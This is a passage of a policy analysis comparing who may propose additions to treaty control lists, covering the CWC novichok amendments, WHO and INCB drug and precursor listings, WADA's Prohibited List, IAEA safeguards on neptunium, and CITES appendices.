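Sanders-Zakre reported in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* that Russia's foreign ministry called the joint proposal scientifically substandard and one of its chemicals "theoretical". The complaint had some basis, since the joint text illustrated each family with a compound that had no known registry number. But listing a family is meant to cover variants before anyone uses them, so the complaint applies as much to listing families as to this proposal. The ministry also suggested that the parties consider the two proposals as a package, which makes the objection look at least partly like a bargaining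 move.

Both proposals had to wait for the Conference in November. Canada (2019) told the Council in July that it still hoped for consensus there. The four proposing states held consultations over the summer, with the secretariat taking part, and Russia submitted a modified text on 24 September. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted the joint proposal and the modified Russian one together, by consensus. According to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia had dropped its resistance once other states accepted its additions.

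Russia's use of the right of initiative produced a longer list than the three allies had asked for. Two of the four remaining items in its proposal fell inside the families in the joint proposal and appear only as examples there. The other two became separate entries, one of which covers certain carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the joint proposal had left out. Russia may have wanted to confuse the question of who attacked Salisbury, or to show that it took the threat seriously.

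The Director-General notified the parties of the changes on 10 December 2019, and they entered into force 180 days later, on 7 June 2020. (Kelle gives 20 June, but the secretariat's notice gives 7 June, which matches the 180-day count.) National law can take much longer. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada. Thailand's industry ministry did not publish a draft to add the four entries to its own list until May 2026, according to ChemRadar's *Thailand Revises Hazardous Substances List, Proposes Adding 4 CWC-Controlled Substances* (2026).

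### What the Director-General's evaluation changed

Fernando Arias, who was Director-General when the proposals arrived, influenced what the parties adopted through his evaluations.

The clearest case is the fifth item in the Russian package, which the secretariat judged did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted its five items together, this was a problem for all of them, and Kelle says it was largely why the Council rejected the package. Russia's modified text had four items. The Conference decision, the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), records that the new text took into account the Director-General's evaluation and the Council's discussion.

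The evaluation strengthened the joint proposal because the secretariat confirmed that the two chemical families had no known use that the treaty permits. A chemical with an important peaceful use is a poor candidate for Schedule 1. Van den IJssel relied on the secretariat's finding when he asked for the Council's support.

In the OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019), delivered just before the Council voted on the Russian package, Arias said that adopting it would require training but no significant increase in inspections, and that existing resources would cover it. He offered the secretariat's help in making the two sets of proposals technically consistent if the Council recommended any of the relevant Russian items. The Council recommended none of them that day, but after the Conference adopted both proposals, the secretariat produced a consolidated text with registry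 numbers for the new chemicals.

None of this bound the parties. Under Article XV, the Director-General describes a proposal's consequences, and Arias told the Council that the decision was up to the states. His influence came from their trust in the secretariat's chemistry. A critical evaluation could help remove an item from a proposal, but if all the proposers had overlooked a dangerous chemical, he could only supply information about it and hope that a government would act.

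### How much of the delay came from the rule

The table divides up the 826 days between the attack and the entry into force of the listing.

| Stage | Dates | Days | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack to joint proposal | 4 March to 16 October 2018 | 226 | No deadline |
| Proposal to Council recommendation | 16 October 2018 to 14 January 2019 | 90 | 90-day limit |
| Recommendation to Russia's objection | 14 January to 9 April 2019 | 85 | 90-day limit |
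| Objection to Conference decision | 9 April to 27 November 2019 | 232 | Date of the annual session |
| Decision to notification | 27 November to 10 December 2019 | 13 | No deadline |
| Notification to entry into force | 10 December 2019 to 7 June 2020 | 180 | Fixed waiting period |

The parties took 407 days from receiving the joint proposal to decide on it, and 600 days from receiving it to bring it into force. Without Russia's objection, the proposal would have passed in mid-April 2019 and could have taken effect around 11 October. The objection therefore delayed its entry into force by about eight months, slightly longer than the wait for a proposal.

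Only those first 226 days could be due to the rule on who may propose. If the Director-General had also had the right to propose, he is unlikely to have used it before the laboratory results of 12 April, and he would probably have waited for the advice he had requested from the Board. A proposal on 3 July would have come 105 days before the three governments' proposal. But if the Council and Russia had then taken as long as they did, the objection would have arrived in late December 2018, after that year's Conference. The decision would still have waited until November 2019, unless the parties had called a special session. To reach the 2018 Conference on the same timetable, he would have had to propose by about the end of May, a month before the Board replied.

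A wider right to propose additions would probably have saved no time after Salisbury, because an objector was willing to use the full procedure. The misunderstanding in April did little harm for the same reason.

The years before the attack are a harder test of the rule that only states may propose additions. The chemicals may have gone unlisted then because nobody outside a few governments had the evidence. The Board's position in 2011 fits this explanation, since a right to propose would have been of limited use to experts who could not confirm the chemicals' properties or even their existence. In May 2018 the Director-General still had to ask governments for information.

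Secrecy is part of this explanation. If the British accusation about undeclared programmes is correct, Russia had the best data and the strongest reason to keep quiet. Other governments may have known something through intelligence and had their own reasons for silence. A proposal has to identify the chemical, and the Director-General must send it to every party, so proposing a chemical reveals what a government knows and spreads information that a poisoner could use.

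The rule is still part of the problem. When governments hold the evidence and only they can propose additions, those that prefer silence can keep a chemical off the agenda without having to defend that choice. If the Board had been able to propose additions, it could have put forward Mirzayanov's published account in 2011. The proposal might well have failed for lack of data, but Article XV would have required the Council to explain its recommendation to all parties, and governments with better information would have had a reason to produce it. It is doubtful that the Board would have taken that step, since it answers to an organisation of states and its experts would have been vouching for claims about chemicals they could not test.

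### No known proposal since 2020

Two more poisonings have given governments a reason to propose an addition since the novichok decision. No government is known to have done so.

In August 2020, within three months of the new entries taking effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW analyzed his samples and found a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The molecule combined features of several newly listed chemicals and seems to have been closely related to a compound listed through Russia's proposal. That entry covers only a single compound. If its drafters had described a family of compounds, as the three allies did in their proposal, the listing might have covered the agent used on Navalny.

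Missing evidence is a much weaker excuse in this case, because the OPCW had reported the laboratory findings by October 2020. A proposer could also have used the novichok entries as a model. Six years later, the gap remains. Governments may think that a listing would add little to the general ban, or that it would publicise the structure of a usable poison. They may also expect Russia to object again, although its objection in 2019 only delayed the result. Whatever the reason, this case is better evidence than Salisbury that a right held only by states can go unused even when the facts are available.

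The second case is epibatidine, a toxin found in poisonous frogs. In February 2026 the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that Navalny had been poisoned with it in prison, where he died in 2024. The UK repeated this finding in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia denied responsibility. Its representative also argued that the OPCW could not discuss such toxins because they belong under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). That argument is weak because Schedule 1 has included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, since 1997, so a party could propose a third.

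The British response has so far concentrated on detection. In October 2026 the UK backed a network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins and called for updates to verification, including through the treaty's 2028 review conference, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. For the Conference that opened on 23 November 2026, TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists agenda items including the budget and elections to the Council, but no change to the schedules.

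The parties and the secretariat have also found ways to deal with unlisted chemicals without using Article XV. In December 2021 the Conference adopted an understanding on the use of aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system in law enforcement. The Director-General said the Board's advice on the subject had been valuable over the years (OPCW, 2022). The secretariat's database of chemical signatures, which laboratories use to identify samples, can also include unscheduled chemicals. The OPCW (2025) reported that its experts had recommended including a new set of validated data on such chemicals. These measures help the organisation recognise an unlisted agent after someone has used it, but they do not oblige any state to declare the agent or open a facility to inspectors.

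## A health agency and a treaty board: the UN drug conventions

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, scientists who notice a chemical missing from the schedules need a government to propose adding it. The UN drug conventions remove that obstacle, at least formally, by also letting the WHO propose drugs and the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) propose precursors, the chemicals used to make them. Both have used this right recently, and their record gives some idea of what it achieves.

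### Three clauses and two expert bodies

The WHO may propose additions under Article 3 of the 1961 convention and Article 2 of the 1971 convention, and the INCB may do so under Article 12 of the 1988 convention. Any party to a convention may do the same under that convention's article. All three articles also cover removing a substance from a list or moving it to another, so a proposer can use them to loosen controls as well as tighten them.

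The body chosen for each convention depends on the kind of evidence that convention needs. The WHO has expertise in dependence, abuse and medical use. The INCB monitors the trade in chemicals, and its 13 members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. Governments use one INCB online system to announce precursor exports in advance and another to share reports of seizures and suspicious shipments.

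The WHO has no formal role in listing precursors under the 1988 convention, as WHO (2009) explained in draft guidance for its own reviews. But the 1961 convention covers substances that are easy to convert into a narcotic drug already on its schedules, so either the WHO or the treaty board could in principle take up some precursors. The guidance advises against placing one substance under two conventions.

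### How a substance reaches the WHO's experts

The treaties don't explain how the WHO forms an opinion on a particular drug. Its Executive Board set the procedure in 2010 by adopting the guidance. The Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of independent specialists selected by the WHO's Director-General, carries out two kinds of assessment.

A pre-review determines only whether there is enough information to justify a full assessment. Paragraph 15 of the guidance allows the WHO secretariat, any member of the committee, or a representative of an organisation that the WHO has invited to the meeting to propose a pre-review. Those organisations may include the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the INCB and non-governmental organisations in official relations with the WHO. The secretariat must then put the substance on the agenda of the first possible meeting.

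An invited non-governmental organisation with supporting information can therefore make the WHO consider a drug, a power that none of the three conventions gives it. The WHO could withdraw this power, because it controls the invitations and can rewrite the guidance without amending a treaty. The resulting pre-review is only preliminary and cannot by itself change a drug's legal status. If the committee thinks the information is too weak, it recommends no further evaluation.

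A critical review is the full assessment behind a recommendation to list. Paragraph 19 sets out four events that start one:

- a party to the 1961 or 1971 convention sends a notification about the substance;
- the Commission on Narcotic Drugs explicitly asks for a review;
- a pre-review ends with a recommendation for one;
- the WHO learns that a substance is clandestinely manufactured, poses an especially serious risk to public health and society, and has no therapeutic use that any party recognises.

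A government's notification goes straight to critical review, however much evidence comes with it. A request from the Commission does too, so the Commission can start work on a drug this way, but not on a precursor.

The fourth trigger is the most open, since the guidance doesn't restrict who may bring the information. A hospital or a police laboratory could do it. But the WHO decides whether the facts fit the description, so an outsider can prompt a review but can't insist on one. A single government can also slow the process, because the committee must go back and do a pre-review if any party later confirms that the substance has a therapeutic use.

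### Early warnings from UNODC

Much of the information about new drugs comes from UNODC, which may not propose additions under any of the conventions. Since 2013 it has run an Early Warning Advisory on new psychoactive substances, which are drugs of abuse that the 1961 and 1971 conventions don't yet control. The advisory includes a portal for toxicology results. It regularly supplies the WHO with data to identify the most harmful, prevalent and persistent of these drugs, according to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026).

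These data help the WHO choose which substances to put before its experts. The committee's 49th meeting, scheduled for 19 to 22 October 2026, had seven on its agenda: three synthetic opioids, two benzodiazepines and two anaesthetics. UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026) refers to earlier UNODC publications on some of them. In March 2025 UNODC warned that laboratories were detecting the anaesthetic etomidate more often on illicit markets, and in June 2026 it published a video about orphines, the family to which two of the opioids belong.

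The WHO is free to ignore such warnings, and it is hard to tell how much difference any one of them makes. The orphine video appeared only four months before the meeting, when the WHO may already have chosen its agenda. Etomidate reached a pre-review 19 months after UNODC's warning. If the committee recommends a critical review and carries it out in October 2027, the Commission could vote in March 2028, three years after the warning.

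The public becomes involved even later in the process. The committee meets in private, but WHO's *Forty-ninth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2026) invited individuals, companies and civil society groups to an online session on the first morning. They could submit written statements up to three days before the session or apply for one of a limited number of speaking slots. Because their statements had to concern items already on the agenda, they could try to influence an assessment but could not start one.

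### Who starts the reviews

It is not clear from a WHO recommendation who asked for the review, because the committee assesses drugs at governments' request as well as on its own initiative. The Commission listed five drugs on the WHO's recommendation in March 2024 and another six in March 2025 (WHO, 2025), but the WHO did not necessarily initiate all 11 reviews. It is clearer how drugs reached the agenda for the two most recent meetings.

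| Expert committee meeting | Substances | Notified by a party | Started through the WHO | Trigger not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48th, October 2025 | 4 | 1 (coca leaf) | 2 (nitazene opioids) | 1 (synthetic cannabinoid) |
| 49th, October 2026 | 7 | 0 known | 2 (etomidate, medetomidine) | 5 (new psychoactive substances) |
| Total | 11 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Coca leaf was on the agenda of the 48th meeting because Bolivia had asked for a review. The two nitazenes, which belong to a family of potent synthetic opioids, were there because the WHO had received information that they were clandestinely made, dangerous and without therapeutic use. This reason, reported in CND Blog's live notes of the public session, *48th WHO ECDD Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2025), matches the fourth trigger almost word for word.

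Etomidate and medetomidine are medicines, so the fourth trigger doesn't apply to them. They were listed for pre-review, whereas a government's formal notification would have sent them straight to critical review. The other six are new street drugs, the kind the fourth trigger is meant for, and no government is known to have notified them. If the WHO started those reviews, it was responsible for ten of the 11.

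Two meetings are too few to show that governments have lost interest. A health ministry worried about a new opioid can send its laboratory data to UNODC or the WHO and leave the paperwork to them. A formal notification is more useful to a government that, like Bolivia, wants something the WHO might not do on its own initiative.

The process is fast by the standards of the chemical conventions. Listing a new chemical under the Stockholm Convention takes at least two and a half years. The committee reviewed the nitazenes and the cannabinoid in October 2025, and the WHO reported the outcome to the Commission on 5 December, according to a United Nations transcript. WHO (2026) reported that the Commission listed all three the following spring, about five months after the committee met.

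### Eighteen precursors, two proposers

In March 2024 the Commission added 18 precursors to Table I of the 1988 convention. The United States had proposed two of them and the INCB the other 16. The same bodies handled both proposals in the same months, so the two cases allow a nearly controlled comparison of a state and an expert board as proposers.

The two chemicals the United States proposed, 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone, are starting materials for fentanyl. In the letter reprinted in the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (2024), the US Secretary of State explained that traffickers had turned to them after the UN listed five other fentanyl precursors. The United States already controlled both chemicals at home. It attached overdose figures, including 70,601 deaths in 2021 involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, and asked for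 a recommendation in time for the Commission's 2024 session.

Nine of the INCB's 16 chemicals were P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and its eight esters (close chemical variants), which traffickers can use to make amphetamine and methamphetamine. The other seven were esters of a similar, already listed acid that can be used to make MDMA (ecstasy). At its May 2023 session, the INCB decided to start the process for the first nine because it was receiving more reports of two of them (International Narcotics Control Board, 2023).

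| | United States | International Narcotics Control Board |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals proposed | 2 fentanyl precursors | 16 precursors of amphetamine, methamphetamine and MDMA |
| Chemicals with reported seizures or other incidents by the vote | 2 | 4 |
| Notification to the Secretary-General | 5 July 2023 | 16 June 2023 (family of nine) |
| Questionnaire to governments | 3 August 2023 | 17 July 2023 (family of nine) |
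| Deadline for comments | 29 September 2023 | 29 September 2023 (family of nine) |
| INCB's assessment sent to the Commission | 23 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 |
| Listing agreed | March 2024 | March 2024 |

The INCB's own proposal got no faster treatment. The Secretary-General took about a month to circulate each notification, governments had the same deadline for comments on both, and the INCB finished both assessments on the same date. The INCB submitted its notification for the family of nine 19 days before the United States submitted its own, but this did not bring an earlier vote because the Commission takes these votes at its annual session in March. The American chemicals went from notification to vote in 258 days and the INCB's in 277.

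The votes were almost identical too. The required two-thirds majority was 36 votes. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Report on the sixty-seventh session* (2024) records 50 votes to none for each of the chemicals the United States proposed. The INCB's acid and its methyl, ethyl, propyl, isopropyl and isobutyl esters got the same result, and the butyl ester passed by 48 to none. By December 2024 both sets were in the official tables published by the United Nations (2024). At least in this case, states didn't object to a proposal for coming from an international body.

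The United States proposed controls on two chemicals that traffickers were already using, while the INCB proposed controls on 12 that nobody was known to have seized.

### Listing chemicals before anyone uses them

The INCB proposed such a broad listing because it had spent a decade responding to new substitutes. The UN listed one amphetamine precursor in 2014, another in 2019 and a third in 2020. Seizures of each fell noticeably after its listing, and traffickers moved on to unlisted alternatives. By 2023 they were turning to P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and its methyl ester. If the Commission had listed only those two, a chemist could have switched to the ethyl or propyl ester and used the same equipment and process.

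One part of this prediction came true before the INCB had finished its assessment. In August 2023, about two months after the notification, a government reported a seizure of the ethyl ester, which the INCB had included purely as a precaution. One seizure is weak evidence about the other esters, but it shows that the concern was practical.

The legal basis is less secure. Article 12 requires the INCB to recommend a chemical for control if it finds, among other things, that the chemical is "frequently used in the illicit manufacture" of a drug. The INCB made that finding for the acid and the methyl ester. It found only that the other seven chemicals in that family were highly suitable for illicit manufacture, and cited a 2022 Commission resolution as grounds for including them. It made a similar proposal for the MDMA precursors (International Narcotics Control Board, 2023). In the Commission's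 debate, the point was raised that not all the proposed precursors met the test of frequent use on current evidence.

That objection seems right as a reading of the words. A chemical that no one has ever seized isn't frequently used in any ordinary sense, and a Commission resolution can't amend a treaty. One could reply that traffickers treat the esters as interchangeable and that it makes sense to assess them as a family. Russia's complaint about the novichok families raised the same problem.

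The INCB had an easier case to make because none of the 16 chemicals has a known legitimate use beyond small amounts for research. All 55 governments that answered the questionnaire on the family of nine either supported listing the acid and its methyl ester or had no objection, and none objected to listing the other seven. A preventive listing of a chemical with a large legitimate market would have met far more resistance, and the INCB would have found it harder to reconcile with the wording of Article 12.

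An expert body with a right of initiative does not always act early. The INCB had known of incidents involving P-2-P methyl glycidic acid since 2012 and had published information about it since 2013, but did not propose controlling it until 2023. It had also covered 4-piperidone in its reports since 2020 and 1-boc-4-piperidone since 2021, but the United States proposed them.

The frequent-use test may explain part of the wait, since the INCB reports that seizures of the acid and its methyl ester became larger and more numerous only from late 2022. If so, the criterion for listing delayed a proposer that had both the knowledge and the right to act. The case of the fentanyl precursors suggests a different benefit of having two kinds of proposer, since one can act when the other hasn't.

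### Judging one's own proposal

Under this arrangement, a body that has publicly asked for a listing may find it awkward to conclude that the listing isn't needed. The problem is more serious because the 1988 convention makes the INCB's assessment determinative on scientific matters, as the 1971 convention does the WHO's, so states that doubt the science have nobody else to turn to within the procedure.

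The INCB is more exposed to this criticism than the WHO. It decided in May 2023 to start the process for the nine chemicals, and it had also assessed them by November. Its reason for including the seven extra esters did not change between those dates. The only outside check in that period was the questionnaire, which asks governments for comments and information. Governments with no chemical industry to protect and no seizures to report have little to contribute to it.

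The WHO divides the work more. Its secretariat gathers the evidence, the expert committee assesses it, and the Director-General makes the recommendation. The 2009 draft of its guidance added a step new to these reviews, in which two further experts check each report and judge the strength of its evidence. The secretariat sends a questionnaire to health ministries and must publish its report at least 30 days before the committee meets. Committee members declare conflicts of interest. Scientists from industry may advise working groups but can't attend the committee's meetings.

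These safeguards protect better against a careless review than against a committee and secretariat that share an outlook. The Director-General picks the committee's members, and the secretariat that compiles the evidence on a drug may also have suggested it. The committee's discussions are confidential, which lets members speak freely but prevents outsiders from seeing whether anyone disagreed. The pre-review helps more with a shared outlook, because it lets the committee say no before the WHO has put much work into the case.

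The final safeguard is that the Commission decides, not the WHO or the INCB. At the Commission's session in March 2026, Singapore reaffirmed that the Commission has the authority to schedule drugs and precursors and that the INCB's role is to review them, according to CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026). That is correct in law, but the votes of March 2024 don't suggest that the Commission is eager to second-guess its advisers. It voted to control the five drugs that the WHO recommended that month, with no votes against and one abstention on each. The vote counts can't show whether members agreed because the proposals were sound or out of a habit of deferring.

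The WHO's expert committee has turned down a listing for ketamine more than once. This is some evidence that a right to propose listings needn't turn assessors into advocates, though there is no equally clear example for the INCB. Such a right might one day be relevant to a scientific body under an AI treaty.

### Ketamine and the power to block

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that some people take recreationally. In 2014 China notified the Secretary-General that ketamine should go into Schedule I of the 1971 convention, the strictest of the four schedules. The notification obliged the WHO to review the drug, although the WHO's committee had advised against international control only two years earlier.

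The committee again advised against controlling ketamine. The drug is on the WHO's list of essential medicines, and in hospitals without reliable electricity or anaesthetic machines it may be the only practical anaesthetic for surgery. The committee feared that control would make ketamine harder to get in those places, and it didn't think abuse was serious enough worldwide to justify the risk. In March 2015 the Commission considered China's request to place ketamine in Schedule IV, the mildest, and postponed its decision. The committee repeated its advice later that year, and ketamine was not listed.

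If ketamine had fallen under the 1961 convention, the law would have been simple. Under that convention, the Commission must accept or refuse a WHO recommendation as a whole, apart from one narrow choice about the additional Schedule IV. It can't list a drug that the WHO has advised against listing. The WHO and the Commission therefore each have a veto over additions.

The 1971 convention gives the Commission more discretion. It can weigh non-medical factors and put a drug in a different schedule from the one the WHO recommended. Whether it can list a drug against the WHO's advice was in dispute in 2015, and the postponement did not settle the question.

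The text supports the first reading more plainly. Article 2 says that the Commission "may add" a substance after taking the WHO's communication into account, and unlike the 1961 convention, it doesn't say that the decision must accord with the WHO's recommendation. The second reading fits the structure of the convention better, because the WHO's view of medical and scientific matters is determinative. If the WHO finds that a drug's abuse isn't a public health problem that calls for international control, the Commission would have to rely entirely on other factors to list it, which would leave the WHO very little role in a case like ketamine.

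Under the 1988 convention's clause on precursors, if the INCB finds that a chemical meets the criteria, it sends the Commission an assessment with any recommendations. The clause doesn't provide for a finding that the chemical fails to meet them. A government whose proposal failed at that point would probably have great difficulty getting a vote.

The Commission's treatment of one of ketamine's chemical relatives shows how much medical use mattered. In March 2024 it placed 2-fluorodeschloroketamine in Schedule II of the 1971 convention by 50 votes to none, with one abstention. The WHO had reported dissociation, agitation and some deaths among users. Doctors had no use for the drug, so controlling it did not deprive patients of a treatment.

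### Bolivia's request on coca leaf

In June 2023 Bolivia used the right of initiative to request a critical review of coca leaf, hoping the WHO would recommend easing or removing the control on it. The leaf is in Schedule I of the 1961 convention alongside cocaine, although people in the Andes have chewed it and drunk it as tea for thousands of years. Colombia endorsed Bolivia's request a year later.

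The WHO commissioned outside academics to review the literature. According to Jelsma (2026), in *The World Health Organization coca review*, they found no evidence of clinically meaningful public health harm from coca leaf and no significant potential for dependence or abuse. The expert committee considered their draft in October 2025. In December, two and a half years after Bolivia's request, the WHO announced that it would recommend no change. The committee acknowledged the leaf's cultural and therapeutic importance but thought that relaxing control could pose an especially serious risk because cocaine is easy to extract from it.

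Jelsma works at the Transnational Institute, which has long campaigned for drug policy reform, and he thinks the decision was badly reasoned. The 1961 convention controls coca growing and the use of the leaf for illicit cocaine in separate articles, and the 1988 convention adds further controls. He argues that these controls would survive if coca leaf were removed from the schedules, and that the committee never explained why it assumed otherwise. He also objects to the choice of experts. None of the 14 came from the Andean region or specialised in coca, Indigenous knowledge or human rights, and their legal advice came from the WHO's own lawyers and observers from the INCB and UNODC.

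His point about the separate articles is strong and deserved an answer. But the 1961 convention's two tests for control help explain the gap between the literature review and the committee's conclusion. A substance needs only to be liable to abuse similar to that of drugs already listed, or to be convertible into one of them. The outside academics' findings bear mostly on the first test. For the second, the World Health Assembly resolved in 1954 that a substance counts as convertible when the ease and yield of conversion create a public health risk, and that doubtful cases should count as convertible too. A harmless leaf can therefore meet the second test. It is fair to ask whether extracting a drug already in the leaf counts as converting the leaf into it, though that is more a legal question than a medical one.

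The outcome also left Bolivia with no means of appeal. The Economic and Social Council can review the Commission's decisions, but under the 1961 convention the Commission can change a schedule only in line with a WHO recommendation, and the WHO had recommended no change. Bolivia could notify the Secretary-General again with new information, but the same committee would carry out the assessment.

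## Treaties that let secretariats or private bodies start a change

The WHO and the INCB, which governments created, can propose drugs and precursors for control. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, administers a treaty that gives a similar power to a private foundation. Under the treaties on nuclear safeguards, wildlife trade and shipping, officials, experts or lobby groups can prepare a change and press for it, but only a state or a body made up of states can take the formal step.

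### How the anti-doping list changes

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a foundation under Swiss law, writes the Prohibited List of substances and methods that athletes may not use. UNESCO's *International Convention against Doping in Sport* (2005) includes the List as Annex I, which binds the parties. Each party must, where appropriate, restrict athletes' access to the listed substances, including through measures against trafficking.

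Under Article 34, after WADA changes the List, it may write to UNESCO's Director-General, who must notify all parties of the change as a proposed amendment to the annex. The amendment counts as approved unless two thirds of the parties object within 45 days. It takes effect 45 days after the Director-General announces the approval, except for parties that have given notice that they refuse it.

That threshold is very hard to reach. Wikipedia's *International Convention against Doping in Sport* lists 189 parties, so 126 governments would have to object within about six weeks to block an amendment. If fewer objected, it would pass, although each objector could still opt out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection sends a proposal to the full conference.

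Article 34 also differs from the usual arrangement in that no state can propose an addition, so a government that wants a new drug on the List has to persuade WADA. It might try Article 33, which lets any party propose amendments to the convention, but half of the parties must consent within six months before the conference will consider the proposal. The conference must then adopt it by a two-thirds majority, and states must ratify it. It is also doubtful that Article 33 covers the annexes, since Article 34 gives them their own procedure.

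The treaty amendment process can just about finish before a new List applies in sport. WADA's Executive Committee approved the 2026 List on 11 September 2025, and it came into force in sport on 1 January 2026 (WADA, 2025). UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List* dates its publication to 24 September. If WADA had written to UNESCO that day and the Director-General had acted immediately at both stages, the amendment could have taken effect on 23 December, nine days before the List applied in sport.

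Sports bodies don't have to wait for the amendment, because the List is mandatory for every organisation that has signed the World Anti-Doping Code, WADA's rulebook for sport. Even if 126 governments objected to a new entry, an athlete who used the drug would still break the rules of any sport that follows the Code. The objections would change only governments' obligations under the treaty, which may be one reason governments accepted such a high threshold.

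Some new drugs are covered without any amendment. The 2005 List named dozens of anabolic steroids and also banned other substances with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effects. This covers variants in advance, as the novichok and precursor families do, but those families define their members by structure alone. The anti-doping wording is looser, so someone has to decide later whether a substance is similar enough.

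### Who governs WADA

WADA is legally a private body, but governments share control of it with the Olympic Movement. The two sides hold equal numbers of seats on its Foundation Board, and the convention's parties support the principle that each pays half of the core budget. The Executive Committee has a similar balance, with some independent members. The Foundation Board approves the Code, and the Executive Committee approves the standards that go with it, including the Prohibited List. They approved the 2027 editions at a conference in Busan in December 2025, according to WAKO Asia's *wada Approved 2027 Code and International Standards* (2026).

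Government representatives have therefore taken part in a decision before UNESCO sends it out for objections. This makes the two-thirds threshold easier to defend, but it reassures states without a seat less. Those states can comment when WADA consults on a draft, and can later object or opt out.

Meldonium is the best-known example of a listing that went badly. WADA banned this heart drug, which was widely used in eastern Europe, from 1 January 2016. Within four months, more than 100 athletes had tested positive, including the tennis player Maria Sharapova. In April WADA had to advise anti-doping bodies that some athletes with low concentrations might have stopped taking the drug before the ban, because it didn't yet have good data on how long meldonium stays in the body. Nobody had corrected this problem during the treaty's objection period. An objection period lets states stop a listing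 they dislike, but it is a poor way to find gaps in the science, particularly if most governments assume that the proposer has done the research.

Governments can also put pressure on WADA through its budget. The United States withheld its 2024 contribution in a dispute over WADA's handling of positive tests by 23 Chinese swimmers, whom the Chinese authorities had cleared. The dispute was about enforcement rather than the List, but it suggests a risk in relying on state funding to keep a private proposer accountable, because a large contributor can use its money to influence decisions that the treaty leaves to the agency.

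### Neptunium and americium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. Article XX of its Statute, the agency's founding treaty, is in effect a short control list. Shea's *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* quotes the article, which defines "special fissionable material" as plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in certain isotopes, anything containing these, and any other fissionable material that the Board of Governors determines. The Board, which consists of 35 member states, can add a material by majority vote without amending the Statute.

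Article XX does not specify who may ask the Board to act. The secretariat can write a paper and the Board can take it up, but the article does not oblige the Board to reach a decision. The secretariat's role is therefore closer to alerting the Board than to having a right of initiative, although an alert from the agency's own technical staff is hard to ignore.

The secretariat used this power in the late 1990s for two by-products of nuclear reactors, neptunium-237 and americium-241. Neither was on the list, and a state that separated either material from its waste did not have to account for it to inspectors as it would for plutonium. Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste* (1999), an article in a newsletter for anti-nuclear campaigners, reported a warning from David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, that someone might already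 have used neptunium in a weapon.

The secretariat prepared a paper on how useful neptunium and americium would be to a state seeking a weapon, and the Board considered it in September 1999. The Board concluded that neptunium posed considerably less risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically no risk at the time. It left the definition in Article XX unchanged and approved a monitoring scheme. Under it, states give the IAEA information on separated stocks and exports through a voluntary exchange of letters, and inspectors check whether certain plants are separating neptunium.

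The Board gave the low risk as its reason, but cost probably made monitoring more attractive. Shea, who worked in the agency's safeguards department, writes that full safeguards require states to declare their stocks, draw up a balance for each facility every year and explain any material they can't account for. The IAEA must verify all of this and set the amount it considers enough for a first weapon, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. By 1999 its budget had not grown for more than ten years, even though it had taken on new inspections in several countries. Full safeguards on two more elements would have added more work.

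A vote to add neptunium would not have bound every state automatically. Under the standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a later addition to Article XX applies to a state only once that state accepts it. A state on the Board can therefore vote against an addition and, if it passes, still refuse to accept it. This makes a short list that a small board can extend less of an advantage than it appears. The need for each state's acceptance may also have favoured monitoring, because a voluntary scheme could start without it.

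It is hard to say whether the Board chose correctly. In 2002 scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States estimated that a bare sphere of about 60 kilograms of neptunium could sustain a chain reaction, not far above the figure for highly enriched uranium. That supports Albright's concern about the material itself, but the Board had to judge how likely states were to separate enough of it to matter. The IAEA has since reported that its monitoring gave no cause for concern, which offers some reassurance, although a state trying to hide its neptunium would be the least likely to volunteer the information.

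The case shows that there is an option between listing a material and doing nothing. The secretariat's paper led to a scheme that provides information about an unlisted material, and the Board can reconsider listing it if the information becomes worrying.

### Wildlife proposals in a government's name

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) restricts trade in the species on its appendices. Appendix I is the strictest, and Appendix II allows trade under permit. Under Article XV, only parties may propose changes to these two appendices. The conference adopts a proposal by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and the change takes effect 90 days later. Within that time any party may enter a reservation, after which the others treat it as a non-party for trade in that species.

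A country can add a species found on its own territory to Appendix III of CITES without anyone's agreement, provided it regulates the species at home and wants other countries' help in controlling the trade. The country can both propose and decide the listing only because Appendix III places lighter duties on other parties.

The treaty's Animals Committee and Plants Committee, made up of experts from each region, review whether listed species are still in the right appendix, but they can't submit the resulting proposals to the conference. According to a CITES checklist (2025), a proposal should have a section on its proponent and another with the supporting statement. A committee can write the supporting statement, but it needs a government to act as the proponent.

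The parties' Resolution Conf. 14.8 governs the periodic review of the appendices. If a committee concludes that a species should move to another appendix or come off the lists, it prepares a proposal or arranges for someone else to do so. The secretariat then asks whether any country where the species lives will submit it. If none will, the secretariat asks the depositary government, which keeps the treaty's official records, to submit it with those countries' comments. Switzerland has been the depositary state since 1973, according to Swissinfo's *Tougher sanctions mooted on illegal trade in animals and plants*.

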